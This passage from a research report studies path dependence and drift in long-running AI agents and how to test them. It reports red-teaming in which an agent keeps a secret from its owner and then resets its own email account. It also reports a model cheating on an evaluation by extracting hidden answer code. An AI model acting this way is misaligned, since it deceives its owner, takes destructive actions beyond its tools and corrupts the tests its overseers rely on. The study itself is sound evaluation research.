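An early event can also change what an agent is able to do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents continuously for two weeks in February 2026 while twenty researchers tried to find their weaknesses. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to email, chat, files and scheduled tasks. Each agent had files containing its personality, operating instructions and memory. These files persisted between conversations, and the agent could edit all of them.

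A researcher, Natalie, asked one agent, Ash, to keep a secret from its owner, and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After Natalie kept pressing and twice approved a drastic solution, Ash reset its email account on its own machine and lost access to its mail. Clearing the conversation afterwards wouldn't have restored the account, so every later task that needed email depended on someone repairing the account.

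Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not estimate how common they are. Ash might have refused on another attempt, and Natalie's persistence contributed to the outcome. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks had been failing until a software upgrade on 10 February. The incident with Ash's inbox is therefore good evidence that one exchange can have effects that outlast the conversation, but it is weak evidence that agents left alone would diverge.

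### Rival explanations

| Case | What else could explain the outcome | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Breakdowns at random times; different replies from simulated suppliers | Large differences between runs; drift towards inactivity; possible path dependence |
| Project Vend | New models, tools and procedures; human rescues; customers losing interest; one history | A lasting trace of one request, but no proof that it changed the shop's success |
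| Andon Market | Human intervention; a quiet location; one history | A stored rule with little effect until people asked about it |
| Stockholm café | Fading novelty; competition; one history | Continuing losses with no established early cause |
| AI Village | New agents, goals and tools; reminders from people; one history | False claims that persisted in memory; habits that recurred across projects |
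| Agents of Chaos | Deliberate pressure; a software upgrade; one history | A lasting change in what an agent could do |

None of these cases establishes path dependence over weeks of real operation. Vending-Bench comes closest because it has replicate runs, but its weeks are simulated and take only five to ten hours of real time. In the cases of the tungsten cubes, the Heifer claim and Ash's inbox, an early event carried over into later behaviour, but none has a comparison run in which the event didn't happen.

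Replacing a model makes causes harder to separate, but it can also help identify them. If a pattern survives the replacement, as the tungsten trend did, the old model can't have been the only thing sustaining it. If the pattern disappears, the cause may be the new model or anything else that changed that week.

Human intervention also distorts the evidence. Claudius once confused a vote on the chief executive agent's name with an election for the job and declared a staff member the winner, so the project's overseers took back control. Andon Labs helped end the Happy Hour, and a human check blocked an agent's email seeking to license algorithms from MIT for a vending machine business. Operators tend to fix the errors that look most damaging, so those errors seem to fade quickly in real deployments. Without supervision, they might have lasted for months.

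## Why short tests miss long-run behaviour

Running an agent for weeks is slow and expensive, so developers learn most of what they know about their agents from tests that last minutes or hours. There are four reasons these tests can miss problems that appear in the third week, and path dependence plays a different role in each.

A short test may end before a rare event happens. If one of the shop's suppliers closes without warning about once in a thousand hours, an agent that handles closures badly will pass nearly every one-hour test. This failure doesn't require path dependence, because the agent would have handled a closure just as badly on its first morning.

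A fresh agent also never enters some states, however often testers repeat the test, because it has no old summaries to misread and no rules it wrote for itself a month ago. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues studied, for example, behaved safely for 60 rounds before its safety collapsed. Such a collapse is drift if it happens in every run, and path dependence if it depends on which notes the agent wrote.

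An agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next hour given no failure so far, may change during a run. It could rise as the agent's notes fill with errors, or fall as the agent learns the job. Here too, a change that follows the same course in every replicate run is drift.

Finally, an average can combine different kinds of run, as the average balances of the simulated vending businesses may do. Such an average can easily obscure path dependence, although differences between tasks or models can produce the same mix of runs.

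### One result after an hour, three after two weeks

Suppose the shop agent has a 99.9% chance of getting through its first hour without a serious failure. If the risk stays the same every hour, its chance of getting through two weeks (336 hours) is 0.999^336, or about 71%, which leaves about a 29% chance of a serious failure.

The Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how long machines last, allows the hazard rate to change. The chance of surviving to time t is

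S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

The scale λ sets how long agents typically last. The hazard rate is constant over time if the shape k is 1, falls if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. For any k, we can choose λ so that the chance of surviving one hour is 99.9%.

| Shape k | Hazard rate | Fails within an hour | Fails within a day | Fails within two weeks | Fails within two weeks if replaced by a fresh agent every day |
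|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6% | 12% |
| 1 | Constant | 0.1% | 2.4% | 29% | 29% |
| 1.3 | Rises | 0.1% | 6.0% | 85% | 58% |

Twenty one-hour tests would produce a failure only 2% of the time, and running more of them wouldn't reveal the shape parameter, k. In 6,720 one-hour tests, testers should expect about seven failures whatever the value of k. If they used the same 6,720 hours for twenty two-week runs, they should expect about one failure if k is 0.7, six if k is 1, and seventeen if k is 1.3.

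The last column shows why operators also need to know how the hazard rate changes with the agent's age. Daily restarts help if the rate rises, but they double the chance of failure if it falls, because each restart returns the agent to its riskiest hours. These figures assume a complete reset, including the agent's notes and its effects on the outside world.

The average hazard rate can also fall without any agent becoming safer. Suppose that in one run in ten, the agent misreads its instructions in the first few minutes and saves the mistake to memory. It then has a 1% chance of failing in each hour, while the agents in the other nine runs never fail. Across all runs, the chance of failing in the first hour is again 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Over two weeks about 9.7% of runs fail, and the average hazard rate falls to about 1 in 26,000 per hour because almost all the fragile runs have ended. This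 would be path dependence, since a chance event in the first minutes determined which runs were fragile.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known data on how success changes with task length come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR gives each model a time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a two-hour task may take an agent half an hour or less.

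METR also treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, three weeks of daily orders in the shop would be a short task done 21 times. But the agent reads yesterday's notes before placing today's order, so one mistake can affect many of the 21 orders. METR's runs are independent, so they can't capture how a mistake in one affects the next.

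To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths:

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. Equal proportional increases in h don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

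By early 2026, the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, according to METR's March note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

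METR's next update, on 20 November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week (reported in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The length of tasks the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The new task set includes much longer tasks, but most of the figures for how long they take people are estimates.

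The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon, because errors in the times humans take to complete tasks affect it less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

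Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. We therefore can't infer how long an agent could run a café from a long horizon in programming.

Even short tests can be hard to score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

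### The debate about the hazard rate

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. On this view, a long task is a chain of steps, and failing at any step ends the attempt. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

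A constant rate also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. People fitted the pattern less well. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%.

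Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, so the hazard rate fell as tasks became longer. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, whose hazard rate therefore fell faster. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but their shape parameters did not clearly improve. Hamilton cautions that the estimates rest on limited data.

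In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard rate probably isn't constant. METR's curve also implies that it falls on long tasks, so the remaining question is how quickly. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted seven others better.

The curves are hard to tell apart because they agree where most of the data are. Take a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, and choose a Weibull curve and a METR curve that both put its 80% horizon at 15 minutes:

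| Curve | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 84% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Weibull with k = 0.82 | 80% | 50% | 1.1% |
| METR's curve with β = 1 | 80% | 50% | 9.1% |

About thirty varied ten-hour tasks would probably be enough to distinguish a 1% success rate from a 9% one. But for a model with a 12-hour horizon, tasks ten times that long would take a person 120 hours, four times the limit of the older task set. The curves also differ for very reliable performance on short tasks, and Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

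METR's March note compared the curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model did best, while the Weibull curve and most other versions of METR's curve did about equally well. The choice of curve changed Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. In one check, METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because the best-fitting curve became steeper. An estimate for day-long tasks can therefore depend on mistakes in tasks that take a few minutes.

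These curves come from comparing success rates on different tasks, not from recording when each run failed, so they don't show how an agent's reliability changes as it runs. As Hamilton acknowledges, the longer tasks in these data are also usually harder, so the effects of length and difficulty are mixed together. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, and reports that this explains the data about as well without using a hazard rate.

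Averaging across tasks could also explain the falling hazard rate. Ord pointed out in 2025 that even if each task had its own constant rate, the average would still fall, because the longest tasks that agents complete tend to be the ones with low rates. Tasks of similar length can differ widely. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A shape parameter below 1 is therefore weak evidence that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs. It is also weak evidence of path dependence, since the differences in hazard rate may come from the tasks and not from early accidents.

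### New kinds of failure on longer tasks

The ways agents fail also change as tasks require more steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced the HORIZON benchmark and collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents that browsed websites, administered computers, queried databases and controlled simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight even if an agent takes fifty actions. They made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together.

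A language model then assigned the failures to seven overlapping types. As tasks became longer, planning errors and memory failures became the main types. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer finished. A single-step task can't expose this error because it has no steps to put in the wrong order. Similarly, a memory failure such as forgetting a restriction can occur only after the agent has read the restriction and then done enough other work.

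HORIZON's results are good evidence that short tasks can miss whole types of failure, not just rare examples of familiar ones. The exact mix of types is less certain, because the researchers checked the language model's labels against human ones on only 40 trajectories. HORIZON also measures length in actions within one task, so it can't show what happens after a week of operation. And because the shift in failure types appears in agents generally as tasks get longer, it doesn't depend on what happened early in a particular run.

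### Runs of twelve hours or more

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measured performance against elapsed time. Five models attempted 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific research and formal mathematics, with three independent 12-hour runs for each model and task. The researchers extended the measurements to 28 hours on 80 tasks and to 72 hours on 18. An agent could test its work any number of times and submit it for an official score during a run.

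Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^β]

where t is the agent's running time, S_max is the highest score it approaches and t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score over the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point.

Performance on individual tasks was much less regular. Some scores rose steadily, while others stayed flat for hours, jumped or fell back. The fit improved as the researchers averaged over more tasks, and they describe the smooth curve as a property of the whole collection. If each score jumped once, at a different time, the average could still rise smoothly. An accurate forecast of the average is therefore little help in predicting how one run will end.

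The measure also can't show decline, because it records the best result so far. An agent that ruins its program in hour 11 keeps its score from hour 10. This makes sense when the goal is to find the best solution, but a shop's customers are affected by what the agent is doing now.

Curves of this kind can cross, so a short test may rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent has a maximum of 40 points and needs an hour to reach half of it, while another has a maximum of 60 and needs four hours, with β equal to 1 for both. After one hour, the first agent leads 20 to 12. They are level after five hours, and after twelve the second leads 45 to 37. The reversal would come from a difference between the agents and would recur in every replicate run, so it would not be path dependence.

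*EdgeBench* found that agents did better when they continued from their accumulated experience than when they started fresh each time. The agents had therefore built up something useful during a run, and separate short tests would have missed its value. To look for path dependence, researchers could run the same model on the same task several times and check whether the run that led after an hour still led after twelve. They would need more than three runs per task, or would have to combine results from many tasks.

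### When short tests are enough

Testers need to repeat a test to separate a lasting tendency from luck, and short tests take little enough agent time to repeat. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. It then usually needs at least one to two weeks to fix technical problems, check for cheating and analyse the results. If each of 1,000 runs lasted two weeks, they would take 336,000 hours of agent time, almost nine times the total for *EdgeBench*.

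Short tests also predict well when the model largely determines the outcome, as it seems to have done in Emergence World, where Grok's agents were fighting on the first evening. GPT-5 either always passed or always failed about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so the result of one attempt at any of those tasks would have predicted the result of the next. A serious failure in the first hour of most runs is reason enough to fix the agent before running a longer test.

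A long run can be equivalent to many short ones if nothing carries over between jobs. If the operator wipes the agent's memory after each one-hour job, and no job changes the conditions for the next, two weeks of work amount to 336 one-hour tests. The 29% calculation applies, and testers can deal with rare events by running more tests or by staging the events, for instance by having a supplier close. Once notes, orders or customers' expectations carry over, an hour-long test can still be useful, but only if it starts from the saved state of an agent that has already run for weeks.

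## Designing tests that span weeks

Suppose a company wants to know whether its shop agent will still be solvent after 21 days, and how much the first few days affect that. The table gives plausible sizes for six kinds of test, in agent-days (one agent running for one day).

| Design | Example | Agent-days |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate runs | 40 runs of 21 days | 840 |
| Paired runs | 20 pairs that differ in one event on day 1 | 840 |
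| Forks from checkpoints | 10 runs saved after day 1, each continued 10 times | 2,000 |
| Tests on frozen copies | A one-hour test of 40 agents, once a week | 5 |
| Long starting histories | 100 one-hour tests from each of 10 saved histories | 42 |
| Simulated clock | 40 runs that take 5 to 10 hours each | 8–17 |

The figures for frozen copies and long histories don't include the runs that produce the agents. Most of the work can run in parallel, so even the forks could finish within three weeks.

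The number of tokens is large but not prohibitive. One run of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, uses more than 20 million tokens, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, so forty runs would use more than 800 million. Bjarnason and colleagues used far more, 25.58 billion, on their short coding runs.

### Replicate runs

Forty replicate runs from the same start would show whether early events predict if the shop can pay its bills on day 21. The experimenters need to choose both the events and the outcome beforehand. If they choose the events afterwards, they will probably find one that matches the outcome by chance.

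The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If 75% of shops collapse after one kind of first day and 25% after another, about 15 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the rates are 60% and 40%, about 97 of each are needed.

Even short tests need to be repeated. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks with time limits of up to 20 minutes, and ran each set-up five times. In 42% of set-ups, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among serious attempts, differences between set-ups explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation between runs of the same set-up. Averaging scores over five runs raises the share explained by set-ups to about 81%. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues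 (2025) recommend 8 to 16 repeats for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

Replicates can also interfere with one another if they share a computer. In *When, Which, and What to Fork*, Wang, Kassem and Barker (2026) gave 64 copies of a coding agent the same software task. With at most 32 running at once, 54.5% succeeded, but when all 64 started together, only 45.2% did. With 128 copies and 64 running at once, the rate fell to 24.7%. The copies were competing for one server's memory, so requests queued and every agent slowed down. A company that launched forty shops on an overloaded server could mistake the effects of the queue for something the agents did.

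Replicate runs alone can't show whether an event after the first few steps affected the outcome, because earlier events may have influenced both, as with the hundredth ball in Pólya's urn. If shops that drop a supplier on day 5 tend to fail, a cash shortage on day 2 may have caused both the drop and the failure. To measure the event's effect, experimenters have to choose which runs get it.

### Changing one early event

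In a paired test, the experimenters copy a run just before the event, let the event happen in one copy and prevent it in the other. For the shop, South's first delivery could arrive two days late in one copy and on time in the other. After 21 days, the experimenters compare how much each copy buys from South and whether it is solvent. Both copies should receive a delivery message of about the same length, because extra text of any kind can change what a model does.

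One pair of copies isn't enough, because the two would soon differ even if both deliveries were on time. Akewar and Ranjan (2026) had this problem in *RippleCP*, where they compared ways of recovering coding agents after a simulated crash. They couldn't control the model's random choices, so they ran each comparison at least twice and randomised which copy went first. In 5 of 24 comparisons, the first two runs gave different results for which option was better, so they needed a third.

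*Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a version that needs fewer runs, used to make training data for agents that use tools. The software restores the same state three times, tries a different decision each time, and then continues at temperature zero. This isolates the decision, but each decision gets only one continuation, so if a decision leads to failure, we can't tell whether it usually would.

Paired tests measure only the effects of events someone thought to try. Experimenters probably wouldn't have thought to test the employee's joke about a tungsten cube in Project Vend. They may also choose an event larger than the accidents an agent normally meets, such as a supplier that never delivers. One way to find realistic events is to run the replicates first and then test the early differences that best predicted the outcome.

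### Forks from saved checkpoints

Forking can measure the combined effect of everything that happened before a given day, including events nobody noticed. Experimenters save several runs at that point, continue each one many times with fresh randomness, and compare how often each run's continuations fail.

The checkpoint has to include everything that affects what happens next. Wang and colleagues saved the transcript, the agent's files and the number of steps it had used, but not running programs. A new agent loaded the transcript as its history, so it didn't repeat the old actions. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, saves the whole disk and the matching context after every turn. It stores only what has changed since the last checkpoint and gives each fork its own place to write, so forks can't alter one another's files.

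Saving the state takes little time compared with running the forks. A checkpoint took 4.41 seconds in Akewar and Ranjan's tests, while continuing one shop from day 1 to day 21 takes 20 agent-days.

For the shop, a complete checkpoint would also include scheduled tasks, bank balances, undelivered orders and whatever the suppliers and customers remember. Nobody can copy a real supplier, and if ten forks email the same one, it will receive ten orders and the forks will affect one another. Forking therefore usually requires simulated suppliers and customers, so it can miss effects that depend on real ones.

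Experimenters should save runs at fixed times, not when a run looks promising. Wang and colleagues used forks to save time. One of their methods started new agents from the checkpoint with the most completed steps, and a batch of 64 finished in 103 minutes instead of 146, with a similar success rate. But the run with the most completed steps isn't typical, so its forks would give a biased picture of where an agent usually stands on day 1.

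### How much of an outcome is fixed by day d

The forks lead to a single number, which is the share of the outcome fixed by the end of day d:

share fixed by day d = variance between checkpoints / total variance

Suppose the company saves a checkpoint of each of ten shops at the end of day 1 and forks each checkpoint many times. For five of the checkpoints, 10% of forks collapse, and for the other five, 70% do. Overall, 40% of forks collapse. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each checkpoint's collapse rate is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance between checkpoints is 0.3² = 0.09. Differences between the shops at the end of day 1 therefore account for 0.09/0.24, or 37.5%, of the total variance. The other 62.5% comes from what happens after day 1.

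The share would be zero if every checkpoint led to collapse equally often, and 100% if some checkpoints always led to collapse and the rest never did. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. Wiedmann and colleagues use it to separate differences between set-ups from luck, and Mustahsan and colleagues do the same for differences between questions.

With few forks, luck makes the checkpoints look more different than they are. Suppose day 1 had no effect and every checkpoint carried a 40% risk. With five forks each, one checkpoint might show a single collapse and another three, and the apparent share would be about 20%. In the worked example, five forks per checkpoint would raise the apparent share from 37.5% to about 50%. The correction is to subtract the variation that luck is expected to add:

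variance between checkpoints = variance of the observed rates − (average variance within checkpoints) / k

Here k is the number of forks per checkpoint. To estimate the variance within a checkpoint, the experimenters divide by k − 1 instead of k. In the example, the observed rates would have a variance of about 0.12, and the average variance within checkpoints is 0.15, so the corrected value is 0.12 − 0.15/5 = 0.09. Wiedmann and colleagues make this correction. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula omits it, which hardly matters with the 64 repeats they mostly used but would matter with five. A corrected variance can be negative, in which case the data show no sign that the checkpoints differ.

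The estimate is still rough. With ten checkpoints and ten forks of each, the margin of error on a share of 37.5% is about 27 percentage points, by a standard approximation. Spreading the same 100 forks over 25 checkpoints, four from each, reduces it to about 22 points. Saving more runs is usually better than forking each one more often, provided each gets at least two forks.

Repeating the procedure later in the run shows when the outcome becomes fixed. Suppose the company also forks the ten shops on days 7 and 14, which takes another 2,100 agent-days, and gets these results:

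| End of day | Collapse rates of the ten checkpoints | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% for all ten | 0% |
| 1 | 10% for five, 70% for five | 37.5% |
| 7 | 5% for six, 92.5% for four | 77% |
| 14 | 0% for six, 100% for four | 100% |

The share is zero on day 0 because every run starts from the same state. More than a third of the outcome is fixed on the first day and most of the rest by the end of the first week. A review on day 14 would come too late for the four failing shops unless someone intervened. If the checkpoints are complete, the true share can't fall over time, because the state on day 7 contains every effect of day 1 that still matters. A large fall in the estimates would suggest chance or something missing from the checkpoints.

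Early events can matter even when the share is small. If half the checkpoints carry a 1% risk of collapse and half carry 7%, the early days have made collapse seven times as likely in some shops as in others, just as in the first example. But the share is only 2.3%, because collapse is rare and most of the variance comes from chance in which shops collapse. Experimenters should report the rates alongside the share. They also need a paired test to identify the event responsible, because the share can't show that.

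### Shorter tests on agents with a history

Testers can also examine an agent's history without running it for another three weeks. For example, they can give scheduled tests to frozen copies of the agent, as Alisch and colleagues did, so that the original never sees the questions.

Each frozen copy needs enough test tasks to distinguish a change in the agent from luck. If an agent handles 80% of difficult requests correctly, it could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100% on a test with ten requests. Testing frozen copies shows only how the agent responds to the chosen tasks. For example, a copy might refuse an improper refund during the test even though the original agent has stopped reading refund requests.

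Testers can also start a new agent with the notes, files and messages of one that has already run for weeks. If the operator keeps histories from earlier runs, a tester can check a new model or a changed scaffold under week-three conditions in an hour. The histories should come from several runs, including some that failed, because one history represents only one path. Each should also include the matching state of the shop. If the notes mention an order that the test shop never placed, the agent may fail because of the mismatch rather than its history.

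These tests can't show what the new agent's own history would have looked like. A cautious model that inherits a reckless model's notes may behave badly with them, though it would never have written them itself. The result is useful to a company about to replace the model in a running agent, but less useful to one starting a new agent.

A simulated clock skips forward whenever the agent has nothing to do, so the agent can build up weeks of its own business history in hours. The simulation has to generate every customer, delay and accident, so it leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of, such as customers who tire of a joke. Skipping forward also removes the time an agent spends waiting. One of Andon Labs' vending machine agents filled its reasoning with talk of nuclear apocalypse during such a wait. A few real-time runs can show whether the simulation gives similar results.

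The number of simulated days can also be misleading. An agent that takes three actions a day builds up far less history in three weeks than one that takes three hundred a day. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring several things, including tool calls, elapsed time and changes to the outside world. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes but changed only two things outside itself, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Those two changes caused the task to fail.

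### Forecasting from early data

If early events affect the outcome, an operator might hope to recognise a failing run in its first days. A forecast of this kind has to work on runs that the forecaster didn't use to build it. Otherwise it may rely only on coincidences, such as the names of the suppliers in the shops that failed.

It also has to beat a baseline that uses only the identity of the model and the task, with no information about the current run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this comparison matters. The paper measures forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

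In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9 across the twenty runs. But it gives all runs of the same task the same score, so it can't predict which of them will fail. On about 80,000 coding runs, a predictor of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.945 across tasks and exactly 0.5 within them.

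In another collection, with 17 models, predictions based only on which model was running had an AUROC of 0.568, while predictions based only on the task's domain and difficulty level had an AUROC of 0.826. A fair baseline should therefore use both the model and the task. In a set of replicate runs, the model and the task are the same, so the baseline scores 0.5 and any higher score has to come from the run itself.

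By this standard, early forecasts are weak. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested published and released monitors along with their own, and these mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks after a few turns. For three Llama models, the score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed near 0.5 even after twenty turns. Among the 17 models, failures were easiest to predict for the weakest, with a score of 0.832, while the scores for the two strongest were 0.444 and 0.490. These runs were single tasks, mostly in programming, so a shop's bank balance after a week might give a better signal.

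A forecast should also use only information available at the time. Some studies make their predictions a quarter or halfway through a run, but nobody knows when those points are until the run has ended. Knowing that a quarter of the run has passed reveals its total length, which can help predict failure because failed runs often differ in length from successful ones. One monitor scored 0.630 at the quarter mark but only 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

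The warning has to come early enough to act on. If the owner takes a day to respond and a new order takes four days to arrive, even an accurate warning three days before the shop runs out of money is too late.

Suppose 40 of 100 shops would collapse, and an alarm on day 3 flags 24 of them along with 12 of the 60 healthy ones. The company restarts all 36 from a completely clean state. About 40% of those, or 14, collapse the second time, as do the 16 failing shops the alarm missed, so about 30 shops collapse instead of 40. An alarm about as weak as the early monitors might flag 22 of the failing shops and 30 of the healthy ones. The company would then restart 52 shops, and about 39 of the 100 would still collapse.

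Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by replaying recorded runs with a limited token budget. Stopping runs early helped only when the monitor's score within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. With their monitor, it was better to ignore the alarms and use the tokens on tasks the agent was likely to solve.

### How errors cluster and spread

A forecast can look much better when experimenters cause the failures. Song and Cai (September 2026), in *World Model Science*, tracked the difference between the true state of a task and the state implied by an agent's actions and messages. In a controlled puzzle where they varied the artificial pressure on the agent, the amount of pressure predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. In simulated customer service for a shop, where pressure arose naturally, early signs of it predicted later failure with an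 AUROC of only 0.616. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well, and adding the pressure signal improved the prediction only slightly.

The high score in the puzzle shows that enough pressure causes collapse, but an operator can't measure the pressure directly. Testers who deliberately damage an agent and then detect the damage have shown only that they can detect that kind of damage.

Song and Cai also found that errors in the customer service runs came in longer bursts than independent errors at the same average rate would. This clustering makes problems easier to miss in a small test. If an agent has a 0.22% chance of an error at each of 64 steps, and the errors are independent, about 13% of runs contain at least one. If the same number of errors come in bursts of five, only about 3% do. Twenty test runs would then have a 43% chance of including an error, compared with 94% if the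 errors were independent.

When each step of the puzzle depended on at least two levels of earlier results, the gap between runs grew much larger than in the simplest version, but it levelled off after about 7 to 10 steps. Song and Cai describe this as consistent with weak chaos. Some levelling off was inevitable, however, because a finite puzzle limits how large the error can get. A gap that stops growing can also last forever, so levelling off doesn't rule out path dependence.

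Their most useful finding for test design is that an agent can keep taking sensible-looking actions after its picture of the task has become wrong. When an action is valid, they score how wrong the agent's picture is from 0 to 1, where 1 is completely wrong. On general research questions, the score reached 0.857 when agents drew intermediate conclusions. In simulated airline customer service, it was between 0.62 and 0.68.

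The shop agent might place an affordable, correctly addressed order for milk because its stock list wrongly shows that the fridge is empty. A monitor that checks each order against the rules would approve it. A long test should therefore check the agent's stock list against the shelves and its payment records against the bank account every day.

Wrong beliefs weren't especially persistent in these experiments. In simulated household tasks, agents left an incorrect state 97% of the time and a successful one 82% of the time. That is reassuring about single tasks, but a single task gives an agent little chance to write a false belief into its notes and read it again the next day.

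### Drift indices

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index to summarise the stability of a group of agents in one number that operators can monitor. The index combines twelve measures, which cover consistency of answers (30% of the index), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%), and a mix of answer length, new types of error and human interventions (20%). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. A group counts as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive 50-interaction windows.

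Rath tested the index only in simulation, using software to model how agents might behave in 847 workflows over 3 to 18 months. Drift cut the simulated task success rate from 87.3% to 50.6%, and remedies such as clearing a drifting agent's context reduced drift substantially. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so an operator can't use them to judge how often real agents drift or whether the remedies work.

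The index also can't show whether a change is good, and somebody would have to judge that even with better data. The index takes an agent's first 20 interactions as the standard and measures how far later behaviour departs from them. If the shop agent learned to avoid South because of an early accident, keeping that habit would count as stability, while later learning to check costs before quoting a price would lower its score.

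Other measures of drift have at least been applied to real model output. Dongre and colleagues applied their divergence measure to real conversations, though these lasted at most ten turns. Song and Cai applied their pressure signal to real agent runs, and its modest result is a reason to expect less from an untested index. Before operators rely on a drift index, it should predict failures in held-out replicate runs better than a simple count of the agent's recent errors does. None of these measures has passed that test over weeks of operation.

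### Restart, memory reset and rollback

When a test or an alarm reveals a problem, an operator can restart the job, clear the agent's memory, or return to a checkpoint.

| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with a fresh agent | The context and all notes | The model, the instructions and anything changed in the outside world |
| Memory reset | The context, or selected notes | Other notes, files, orders, accounts and what other agents remember |
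| Rollback to a checkpoint | Context, notes and files written since the checkpoint | Errors older than the checkpoint, sent messages and payments |

The best evidence on rollback comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, an AI model read the full record, found where the error began and judged whether restoring the agents to their state just before it would have been enough. It judged that this would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would probably have repeated it. In the other 4, the error had spread to shared information that a local rollback doesn't restore.

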